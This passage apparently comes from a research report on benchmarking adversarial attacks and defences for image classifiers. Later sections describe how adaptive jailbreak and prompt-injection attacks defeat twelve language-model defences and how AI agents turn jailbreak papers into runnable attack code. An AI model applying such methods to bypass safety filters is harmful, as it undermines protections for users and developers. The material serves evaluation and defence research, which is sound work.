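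The maintainers can update the scores without rerunning old attacks because each run saves the distances, the number of passes and the running time to a file. The inventor of a new attack runs it on the models and shares the file. AttackBench takes the smaller of the old and new distances for each photograph, then recalculates every score. The old files always cover the required range because adding an attack never raises ε₀.

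This works only if the software can match results photograph by photograph. If one attack breaks two photographs at 2 and 8, and another breaks them at 8 and 2, the attacks have identical curves, but the frontier is at 2 for both photographs. AttackBench therefore labels each result with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the photograph. Cinà and colleagues preferred this to sharing the photographs, which might have infringed licences. The hashes also guard against changes in the data set, because an altered photograph gets a different hash.

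### What stored results cannot repair

A new model has no stored results, so adding one to the CIFAR-10 list with the full pool of attacks would take 102 new runs, some using old code that may no longer work. If the maintainers ran only the popular attacks, the new model's frontier would be weaker than the other models' frontiers, and its scores would be too generous. Removing a model takes no new runs, but it can reorder the list.

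The query budget is just as hard to change. The stored file gives only the best distance after the whole run, so it can't show what an attack had found after 500 passes or would have found after 10,000. In their later work, Scionis and colleagues record the distance every 10 passes, so they can recalculate results for any smaller budget, but a larger one still needs new runs.

A wrong distance can do more damage. One that is too large usually hurts only the score of the attack it belongs to, but one that is too small becomes part of the frontier, and no attack with correct distances can beat it. In the original example with A and B, suppose a faulty third file lists a distance of 1 for photograph 4, where the true best is 7. ε₀ falls to 5, A drops from 0.82 to 0.33, and B drops from 0.73 to 0.44, which puts B ahead of A.

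AttackBench's files don't include the altered images, so nobody can check a distance from the files alone. Every score depends on these distances, so the maintainers could ask for the images whenever a submission improves the frontier. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs in single precision, the images would take up only about 120 megabytes per model.

The published tables already contain a score that doesn't fit the formula. TorchAttacks, a public library of attacks, has its own version of APGD. With Euclidean distance on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it made one forward pass and no backward passes. Its success rate was 5.2%, which is the share of photographs the model gets wrong without any attack. It should therefore score 0, but the table gives it 0.662, just ahead of a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that succeeded on every photograph. The other four models show the same pattern,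 and its average score of 0.63 keeps it off the list of the five worst attacks.

This error doesn't affect the frontier or the leaders, but anyone could have spotted it by comparing the success rate with the clean accuracy. The cause may be how the code handles batches. In a separate test, which used one photograph at a time and measured each attack by its largest single change, the same library's APGD performed about as well as the original. APGD also ranked above APGDt, by 0.985 to 0.977, the reverse of their order in the main ranking.

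### What has been added since publication

In the AttackBench paper, which appeared on April 11, 2025, Cinà and colleagues promised "a continuously updated leaderboard". In August 2025, the AttackBench website still gave the paper's counts of models, attacks and comparisons. Those figures show no additions, but four months is too short to call the ranking neglected.

The software has changed more visibly. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, describes an installable package that had its own code repository and had reached version 1.0.9 by June 2026. The package rebuilds the framework in separate parts, so a user can run one attack on one model without setting up the whole benchmark. Its list of supported attacks adds SuperDeepFool, which is not in the original paper, but omits σ-zero, the clearest winner in the original ranking. It also marks some other combinations of attack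 and library as missing or not yet working. An earlier test release from Cinà and colleagues has the same list, so the work between the two releases added no new attacks.

The package makes it easier to produce results, but a result enters the ranking only if someone runs the attack on the benchmark's models and submits the file. The example in the package's instructions runs one attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and prints a success rate, which isn't a complete leaderboard entry.

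In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues, including Pintor, Biggio and two others from the original team, released another benchmark, aimed at combining attacks and ranking defences. It has its own website, a new pool of attacks and 30 models. The group is still active, but researchers who visit only the original leaderboard could miss its newer work. They also can't transfer scores directly between the two lists because the attack pools and models differ.

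### How far nine image classifiers can stand for other systems

Each of the five models counts for a fifth of an attack's average score, so a single model can change the ranking considerably. FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, is an example. With Euclidean distance, the best-known public version of FAB in the tables scores between 0.861 and 0.974 on four of the CIFAR-10 models and 0.012 on the gradient-hiding one, which it fools on almost every photograph but only with enormous changes. Its average is 0.754, well outside the top five. Without the gradient-hiding model, FAB's average would be 0.940, second only to DDN's 0.953, and APGD would fall from joint first to fifth.

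There is a good argument for keeping such a model in the set. Someone testing a new defence often doesn't know whether it hides gradients, and an attack that fails when gradients are hidden could make a weak defence look strong. But there is no particular reason for gradient hiding to count for a fifth of the score. A researcher testing an ordinary adversarially trained model would do better to look at the scores on the models most like it, and on those FAB is well worth running.

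The frontier on the gradient-hiding model is also less trustworthy than the others, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. If the defence weakens them all, the best of them still scores close to 1. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their own pool does not faithfully evaluate such defences. Attacks that need only the model's outputs might find much smaller changes, but AttackBench doesn't include any.

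The evidence is better for more ordinary image classifiers. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations of attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The average optimality score differed by less than 0.004 between the two groups. This suggests that well-chosen combinations also work on new models, at least when the models classify the same kinds of photographs and mostly use adversarial training. The result is weaker evidence about single attacks, because one attack in a combination can succeed where another fails.

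It is less certain that results on small photographs carry over to large ones. Cinà and colleagues saved computing time on ImageNet by leaving out implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10, so they would have missed any attack that is poor on small photographs but good on large ones.

Results carry over even less well when the attacker can't see inside the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on substitute models and hopes they also fool the real one. *TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) tested such attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder settings. AttackBench's ranking can't help much here, because an attack that finds the smallest possible change on one model may produce an image that only just fools that model, and a slightly different model could easily classify it correctly.

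Outside image classification, the size of a change may not be a meaningful way to compare attacks. Cinà and colleagues restrict the present benchmark to gradient-based attacks on image models and mention malware detection as a possible extension. An attacker who alters a malicious program has to keep it working, and a small change to its bytes can break it, while adding a large block of unused code does no harm. The benchmark's five stages could still be used to rank such attacks if another measure replaced the size of the change, but people who protect malware detectors should not use the present scores to choose attacks.

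## Ranking defences against attackers who adapt

RobustBench ranks defences by testing every model with the same fixed set of attacks. Real attackers can adapt to the defence they face, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well a defence would withstand them.

### How a model gets onto RobustBench

To get a model listed, its developers need a public paper describing their method and must share the model's weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with everyone. The maintainers then run the attacks themselves instead of copying the paper's figure. They sometimes list a model before they have its weights, based on the developers' own run of the standard attacks, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it if the weights never arrive.

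Croce and colleagues also exclude three types of model:

- *Models whose gradients are mostly zero.* If a model first rounds every pixel to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, and an attack that follows the gradient has nothing to follow.
- *Models with random components.* The same photograph may get different answers on different runs, which makes the gradient noisy and means that robust accuracy is no longer a single number.
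- *Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input*, for example by searching for a clean version of the photograph before classifying it. Calculating gradients through such a search is very difficult or very expensive.

All three features can make standard attacks fail, usually without making the model much more robust. RobustBench acknowledges an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomised smoothing.

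Croce and colleagues accept that these rules bias the list. They valued reliable scores more than openness to every kind of defence, and they promise to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded models. Until then, a defence's absence from the list doesn't show that it is weak, and the top entry is only the best of the models the maintainers know how to test.

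The rule against randomness has held up well. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, adds noise to copies of a photograph at several resolutions and combines the answers from different layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255. The standard attacks left it with 61.8% accuracy, which would be enough for about 25th place on RobustBench. Zhang and colleagues then found that the step that combines the answers was hiding useful gradients. They built adversarial examples on a copy that took a simple average instead, and these lowered the real model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness and tuning the attack lowered it to 11.3%.

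The first version of the outside test also had an error, a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found it. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate script. RobustBench's maintainers could ask anyone who challenges a score to do the same.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

The standard set of attacks is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the photographs for which the previous attacks failed.

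The first attack, APGD, changes the photograph step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best image it has found. It measures error with cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

Cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, even if a small change to the photograph would fool the model. The second attack is therefore a version of APGD with another measure of error, the difference of logits ratio:

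DLR = −(z_correct − z_rival) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_correct is the model's raw score for the correct class, z_rival is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the ratio is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, the model gives the same answers with far more confidence, but the ratio is still −0.4. APGDt in AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula, with nine wrong classes as targets.

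The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the model's output closer to a mistake.

The four attacks fail on different models. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports one CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy against the first attack and 41.16% against the second. Another model used k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. FAB found no adversarial examples for this model, but its accuracy fell to 32.34% against the better version of APGD, 20.44% against Square Attack, and 18.50% against all four attacks together.

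That result led to the warning flag on RobustBench. An attack with access to the whole model should do at least as well as one with access only to its output. If Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, the gradients are probably misleading, and AutoAttack displays a warning that its result may be unreliable. The k-winners model had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on it from 30 random starting points instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

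RobustBench has one column for the AutoAttack result and another for the lowest accuracy that any known test has found. It ranks defences by the second column.

### What further tests have changed

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was an adversarially trained network from 2024 whose training data included 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly and 73.71% under attack. Bunzel gives the top result as 75.28%, but that is the AutoAttack score of the second-place model, whose best known robust accuracy is 73.10%.

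The second-placed model uses the defence from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds an operation in front of each activation function of an already trained robust model. If a value lies close to its average, the operation replaces it with the average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the correct label, but an attacker can exploit them.

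Within that range, the operation's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues point out that this hinders training, so they add the operation afterwards. It also hinders gradient-based attacks. But the admission rule excludes only models whose gradients are zero in general, and the warning flag was not raised. A later test replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and the scores fell.

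The table compares the defended models with the models their developers started from. It includes another add-on, a component called a stable neural ODE that sits on top of an existing network. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate list for that data set, which contains photographs in 100 classes.

| Added defence | Original model, best known | With the defence, AutoAttack | With the defence, best known |
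|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE on a CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the add-on defence seems to help under AutoAttack, but the best known figure is lower than the original model's. These lower figures remove the evidence that the add-ons help, but they don't prove that the add-ons do harm, because the testers may have worked harder on them than on the original models. The neural ODE model would rank fifth on AutoAttack scores alone but actually ranks 16th.

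Developers can get an inflated score without trying to game the list. Amini and colleagues tried several values for the width of the range around the average and kept the one with the best measured robustness, as long as ordinary accuracy held up. Suppose one setting makes 50 more photographs truly robust, while another only keeps the attack from finding 200 adversarial examples. The second setting scores higher, so an honest developer who selects by score will choose it. The more settings developers try against the same fixed attacks, the more likely they are to find one whose weaknesses those attacks miss.

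The column of best-known figures corrects this only where somebody has looked for a lower figure. Of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 list, 16 have a best-known figure below their AutoAttack score. Twelve of these come from the developers' own tests, and the largest difference among them is 0.37 points. For the other four, the differences are 2.18, 3.14, 7.08 and 11.10 points. The two figures are the same for the remaining 83 entries, and a reader can't tell whether a model withstood a determined attack or nobody tried one. The maintainers could fix this by also listing failed attempts, with the time and computation each one took.

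### Attacks built for one defence

Researchers knew about this problem before RobustBench existed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, which almost nobody did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen defences and substantially lowered their accuracy. One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all. According to RobustBench, the attack they used on it cut the accuracy of another model with the same defence to 0.16%.

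The team relied mostly on careful reading. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original test might have been too weak, built an attack to check the guess, and revised it. Their attacks were simpler than those the developers had used and relied on well-known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen isn't an estimate of how many published defences would fail. But all thirteen had passed peer review, and the team reported every defence it had selected.

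No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, no ranking can include such attacks as a routine step. RobustBench's FAQ likewise states that adaptive tests "cannot be standardized by definition".

Language models may make it possible to standardise attacks that are tailored to each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether these models can break image defences without human help. The task suits automation because success is easy to check by running the defended model on the altered images and counting its mistakes. *AutoAdvExBench* described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. If an agent can study each new entry and attack it, RobustBench could give every developer the same agent and the same budget,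 which would standardise the procedure even though the attacks differ.

### Twelve language-model defences

Defences for language models face two main threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to try to make it act against its user's interests. Developers often test their defences against a fixed collection of old attacks, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack because the attacks don't adapt to the model being tested.

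Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four general methods: following gradients, training another model by reinforcement learning to write attacks, searching by repeated variation and selection, and asking people to break the defences. In the automated methods, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the target's responses and uses the promising attempts to write the next batch. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they expected to work best.

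| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
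| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. An adaptive search on the same benchmark succeeded 96% of the time. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. A ranking based on the fixed attacks would have put all three defences near the top.

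The new rates describe an attacker with plenty of computing power and many attempts, who in the tests of filters could also see the filter's confidence score. An ordinary user who tries once or twice would do much worse. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken but didn't measure how much effort it took. That is the right test for a claim of robustness, but a company deciding whether to install a cheap filter would also want to know the effort. The researchers agree that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

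Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each developer's own test procedure, so the tasks and attacks differ from row to row. The table is therefore not a ranking either, and PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve defences.

People did even better than the programs. More than 500 participants in an online competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every case. That compares one program with hundreds of people, so it is weak evidence of any one attacker's skill. A ranking also couldn't practically repeat this test under the same conditions, because nobody can hire the same 500 people for every new entry, and even if someone did, they would have learned from the earlier ones.

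### When the budget changes the order

RobustBench compares image models at a single perturbation budget, so its ranking could change at another budget even if the attacks were perfect. The newer benchmark by Scionis and colleagues addresses the choice of both attacks and budget.

They build a combination of attacks step by step. At each step, they consider giving any attack in the pool more queries, in blocks of 100, and choose the option that gains the most optimality per extra query. They save the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per photograph. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so a user can start with the smallest and continue the same run if the result is unclear.

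They then compared the largest combination with AutoAttack on the 13 models they had held back for testing, at the standard budgets:

| Measure of change | Models on which the combination matched or beat AutoAttack | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

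A stronger attack leaves the model with lower accuracy. RobustBench's main list limits the largest change to any single input value. Under that limit, AutoAttack was slightly stronger and never needed more than 6,691 queries, so there is no reason to replace it there.

The advantage for Euclidean distance is also smaller than it looks. The biggest gain was on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, but its developers had trained it against a different kind of change. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only against Euclidean changes, the two tests' results differ by at most 0.1 points. RobustBench generally lists a model under the threat model its developers trained it for, so switching tests would probably change its Euclidean ranking little. The new combinations are more useful for finding out how robust a model is to changes it wasn't trained for.

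The choice of budget has a larger effect. At the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model keeps 70.3% accuracy and another keeps 58.9%, but the second overtakes the first at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues recalculated AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under Euclidean distance. On ImageNet, the largest single change for each of the ten models was at least two places.

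Some of this movement matters little in practice. At budgets close to zero, models are ranked almost by ordinary accuracy, and at very large budgets, nearly every model fails. On the list with the largest single change, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models swap places above the standard budget, so most of the reordering must happen at smaller budgets. Still, the order at 8/255 may not apply for a user whose threat model allows 2/255.

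### A ranking without a chosen budget

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which covers all budgets at once. For each photograph, they find the size of the smallest change that fools each model and keep the largest size. These sizes describe an imaginary model that is as robust on each photograph as the most robust real model for that photograph. A model's index is the area under its curve of robust accuracy against budget, divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve.

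As with AttackBench's scores, the areas are simple totals. A photograph that takes a change of size 6 to break adds 6. Ranking by the index is therefore the same as ranking by the average size of the smallest change found for each photograph, counting those the model gets wrong from the start as zero.

Suppose models P and Q are already on the list, and someone adds R:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Total | Index before R | Index after R |
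|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 11/15 = 0.73 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| R | 2 | 10 | 3 | 15 | – | 15/20 = 0.75 |

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the pool of models. Adding the new model lowers P's score from 0.80 to 0.60, although P hasn't changed. But P stays ahead of Q, because the new model changes only the number that both totals are divided by. This is an improvement on AttackBench's score for attacks, where a new entry can make old ones swap places. To keep the scores stable as well, Scionis and colleagues have fixed and released their pool of models.

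A stronger attack could still reorder the list, since it might shrink the distances for one model more than for another. In practice, the order was fairly stable. There were eight lists, one for each combination of data set and measure of change, and six of them stayed the same between 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

The index also gives a lot of weight to photographs that are very hard to attack. R comes first because fooling it on one photograph takes a change of 10. At a budget of 3.5, P gets two photographs right and R gets only one. This also happens with real models. A CIFAR-10 model by Sven Gowal and colleagues leads the index for the largest single change with 87.7, and the next model has 83.8. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the Gowal model has 66.5% accuracy and the other has 67.8%. A user who knows that 8/255 is the relevant limit should choose by the AutoAttack figures, while the index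 suits a user with no particular limit in mind.

Users still have to choose how to measure the change. The Gowal model ranks first of 20 by largest single change and 16th by Euclidean distance.

### The case for a cheap minimum

Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and their results support that. They ran it on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers, and for 48 of them measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The one remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported. AutoAttack needed no tuning for any of these models, so a developer can run it before publishing and a reviewer can ask for it.

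AutoAttack can also be very accurate. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is provably robust on 32.24% of the test photographs, and it still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack. The attacks therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the photographs. For a model that classifies handwritten digits, the corresponding figures are 93.32% and 93.96%. The developers trained both models to make their robustness easy to prove, which may also make them easier to attack, so AutoAttack could miss more adversarial examples on other models.

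Maintainers could add a check, which takes little compute, of whether the attacks work on a particular entry. Zhang and colleagues used one on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. They retrained the model's last layer so that every photograph was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the developers' original attack. The attack succeeded on only 60% of the photographs, a clear sign that the original test was too weak. Unlike RobustBench's flag, this check doesn't rely on one attack in the set outperforming the others.

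Language-model defences have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet. Nasr and colleagues consider their automated attacks promising but less reliable than the standard attacks on image models. Evaluators can still use a fixed collection of old attacks to reject defences that fail it, but not to tell which of the passing defences are good.

Shorter tests can also save work when a user compares two image models. More queries can only lower a model's measured robustness, so a new model that already scores below the current one at every budget after 4,000 queries can't end up with a higher score. Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting it without running the other 8,000. The new model could still be more robust if the attacks happen to work badly on the current one, so the user should be confident in the current model's score before using this shortcut.

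## Keeping attack code correct and up to date

A ranking of attacks is really a ranking of programs, and two programs that carry the same attack's name can perform very differently. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by their sum, AttackBench gave APGD an average optimality of 90.9% in one version and 26% in another. The better version is the code by APGD's inventors. The weaker one is in ART, a popular library of attacks. (Cinà and colleagues later credited the 90.9% to a different library, AdvLib, but the results for individual models show that AdvLib's version averaged about 81%.)

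### Why versions of one attack differ

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low score to restarts. APGD begins at a random point near the photograph. The original code runs the attack from one such point, while ART runs it from five by default. In AttackBench's search for the smallest change, five restarts at each budget use up the allowed passes before the search reaches the small budgets. ART's version still fooled the models on 98.8% of the photographs, but with much larger changes than necessary.

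The restarts aren't a bug. They normally make an attack stronger, and a researcher who tests a single budget with plenty of computing time may want them. The 26% partly reflects a poor fit between ART's default settings and AttackBench's rules. Restarts may not fully explain it, though, because ART's APGD averaged about 72% for Euclidean distance and 77.5% for the largest single change. If ART restarts five times under every measure, something specific to the sum of the changes probably widened the gap.

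Another difference is the loss function, the measure of error that the attack tries to increase. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2% with Euclidean distance and AdvLib's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy, which can fail on very confident models, and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio. Here the inventors' own code was the weak version, so a library that copied it faithfully would have copied the weakness too. AdvLib's version isn't always better, though. On the CIFAR-10 model built for certification, it scored 70.6% with Euclidean distance and the original scored 81.1%. (AdvLib is the work of Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed, who also helped create AttackBench.)

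Some code also runs unnecessary passes. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A programmer can subtract the scores and run one backward pass, or run a backward pass for each score and subtract the gradients. Both methods give the same gradient, but the second takes twice as many backward passes. ART's version uses the second method. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, it made about 475 forward passes per photograph before reaching the limit, while AdvLib's made 999.

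### Five reported errors

The conference paper on AttackBench mentions five programming errors but describes only three. In the first version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues list all five:

| Attack | Where the code comes from | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| BB | Its inventors | Crashes unless every starting image already fools the model |
| DeepFool | TorchAttacks | Crashes if a label in the batch equals the number of classes |
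| FAB, for the sum of the changes | TorchAttacks | Crashes because the code has no case for this measure |
| FMN, for the number of changed values | Foolbox | Crashes when it cuts the change down to the allowed size |
| JSMA | ART | Can aim only for a chosen wrong label, not for any wrong label |

The last of these is a missing feature rather than an error. The other four are crashes, which a tester would normally notice.

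An attack that crashes can still receive a misleading score. The published results include the TorchAttacks version of FAB, which crashes. Like the same library's APGD, it seems to have found no adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 models, yet its optimality averages about 58%. ART's APGD fooled the models on almost every photograph but scored only 26%, which is a reason not to assume that the lowest score belongs to the worst code in the collection.

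### How weak code makes a model look safer

An attack program that doesn't work can make an undefended model look robust. With Euclidean distance and no limit on the size of the change, Foolbox's version of BB succeeded on 5.4% of photographs against the undefended CIFAR-10 model, which gets 5.2% wrong without any attack. A tester who used only this program would report a robust accuracy of 94.6%, even though several other attacks fooled the model on every photograph.

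The same tester would report 91.4% for the adversarially trained model and less for the other three, so the undefended model would come first at any budget. When an attack finds almost no adversarial examples, the ranking reflects ordinary accuracy, which tends to be highest for undefended models. Broken attack code therefore biases a ranking of defences towards models that gave up no accuracy for robustness.

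Cinà and colleagues warn on their site that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results, and that their findings could lead to "a complete re-evaluation" of the field. They haven't measured how many results are wrong. That would require rerunning old evaluations with better code, which is a large job.

In 2019, Xiang Ling and others published DEEPSEC, a platform meant to end inconsistent testing, and used it to test 16 attacks against 13 defended models. Nicholas Carlini wrote a critique of DEEPSEC the same year, which Cinà and colleagues cite as evidence of flaws in the platform's attack code. A faulty attack on a shared platform affects any comparison that uses that attack, and readers may trust the results more because the set-up looks uniform.

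In 2022, Maura Pintor, Carlini and others classified the ways gradient-based attacks fail and proposed six indicators that a program can check, each with a fix to try. In one such failure, the attack returns the last image it produced instead of the best one. AttackBench's wrapper corrects this.

### Checking new attack code before accepting it

The maintainers of a ranking could use these lessons to test attack code before accepting it. They would start with the checks that take little compute, most of which need only an undefended model and a few hundred photographs.

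1. *Run the code on awkward inputs.* Include photographs that the model already gets wrong, use every label, and try every measure of change and type of goal that the code claims to support. Then repeat the run one photograph at a time, since the answers shouldn't depend on the batch. This step should expose all five faults in the table.

2. *Count the passes.* An attack that relies on gradients has to make backward passes. Foolbox's BB made 634 forward passes per photograph on the undefended model and an average of zero backward passes.

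3. *Remove the limit on the change.* An attacker who may replace the whole photograph should always succeed. If the success rate stays well below 100%, the code or its settings are wrong. DeepRobust, another library, has a version of the standard attack PGD that reached only 21.1% on the undefended model with Euclidean distance.

4. *Check the images with separate code.* A short script can confirm that each image fools the model within the limit. It should also compare the image that the attack returned with the best one it found along the way.

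5. *Give the attack more work.* A larger budget should never leave more photographs unbroken. If doubling the number of steps still produces many new successes, the original run was too short. An attack with many steps should also beat one with a single step. ART's APGD fails this test under the sum of the changes. It scored lower than ART's FGSM, which takes one step at each budget, on three of the five CIFAR-10 models. On the adversarially trained one, the scores were 3% and 22%.

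6. *Compare versions with the same settings.* Match the restarts, the loss function and the number of passes, then keep the version that finds the smallest verified changes. If the inventors' code loses, it should not get special treatment.

ART's APGD would pass the first four steps, because it runs, uses gradients and eventually fools the undefended model on every photograph. The slower comparisons are therefore worth the extra time. The maintainers should also repeat the test whenever a library changes, since an update can alter a default without causing an error.

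Passing all six steps shows that the code works, but not that the attack suits a particular defence.

### Letting AI agents write the attack code

Someone has to write each new attack as code that the ranking can run, which takes skilled people a lot of time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), released in February and revised in July, uses AI agents to turn a paper about a jailbreak into a program that runs in a common test framework.

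Three agents share the work. The planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, copying any prompt templates word for word. The coder (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) writes the program from the plan and fixes it until it runs. The auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the plan line by line. It rejects the program if a step is missing, a default setting differs or the coder has added something undocumented that changes the attack's behaviour. The coder corrects the program and the auditor checks it again, up to a fixed number of rounds. If the last round ends without approval, the system uses the program anyway.

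The auditor reads the code but doesn't run it. The coder's own test script must work on at least one example, which shows that the program starts but not that the attack is effective. To check effectiveness, the system then runs the attack on the paper's target model and data set and compares its success rate with the paper's. If the new rate is more than 10 points lower, another agent gets one chance to find and fix the problem.

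Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks this way, at an average of 28.2 minutes each, or about 14 hours of machine time in total. A small team of engineers might take weeks or months to build the same collection. Fang and colleagues chose only papers that reported results on one of two standard sets of harmful requests. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable official code.

The team reproduced five attacks twice, once with their official code and once from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. For one complicated attack, using the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. A ranking that rebuilt its attacks from papers alone would probably make the target models look safer than they are.

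### What a small average gap hides

Across the 30 attacks, the reproduced success rate was on average only 0.26 points higher than the published one, but the individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. The average is small because the gaps nearly cancel: the attacks that came out too strong add up to +92.5 points, and those that came out too weak add up to −84.8.

The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is a better guide to how far off a typical reproduction is. Fang and colleagues report an average of 5.7 points, but for three attacks the printed gap doesn't match the two rates beside it. Recalculating from the rates gives an average of 5.9 points. Thirteen attacks came within two points of the published rate, and ten missed it by eight or more.

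Errors of this size can reorder a ranking. According to their papers, the attacks PUZZLED and SATA-MLM succeed 86.7% and 68% of the time. In the reproductions, PUZZLED fell to 79.2% and SATA-MLM rose to 88%. Both attacks had the same target model, source of harmful requests and judge model, so differences in set-up don't obviously explain the reversal.

The repair step also raises the average, because it applies only to attacks that come out too weak. It improved five of the six attacks it was used on. SATA-MLM came out 20 points too strong and was not reviewed this way. Fang and colleagues attribute its gain to better retries and a steadier focus on the main hidden word. The resulting attack is useful but not quite the one in the original paper, so a ranking that lists it under the old name would credit the inventors with a result they didn't get.

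A perfect match would not prove much either, because the published figure may be wrong. If the coder works from the inventors' code and that code has a bug, the copy can have the same bug and the same success rate. On ImageNet, for example, a faithful copy of the original APGD would score about 36%, the same as its source, and still be far weaker than AdvLib's version. The auditor checks default settings, so it would probably catch a change like ART's five restarts, but it would have no reason to flag a weak loss function that the inventors chose themselves.

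The comparison also depends on who judges whether an attack succeeded. Three of the papers used human judges, and Fang and colleagues replaced them with GPT-4o. If both the program and the judge differ from the original, their errors can cancel out and produce a matching success rate by accident. Among other checks, the team manually reviewed whether the programs do what the papers describe. That review is better evidence of a faithful copy than a matching success rate, though it can't show that the original result was sound.

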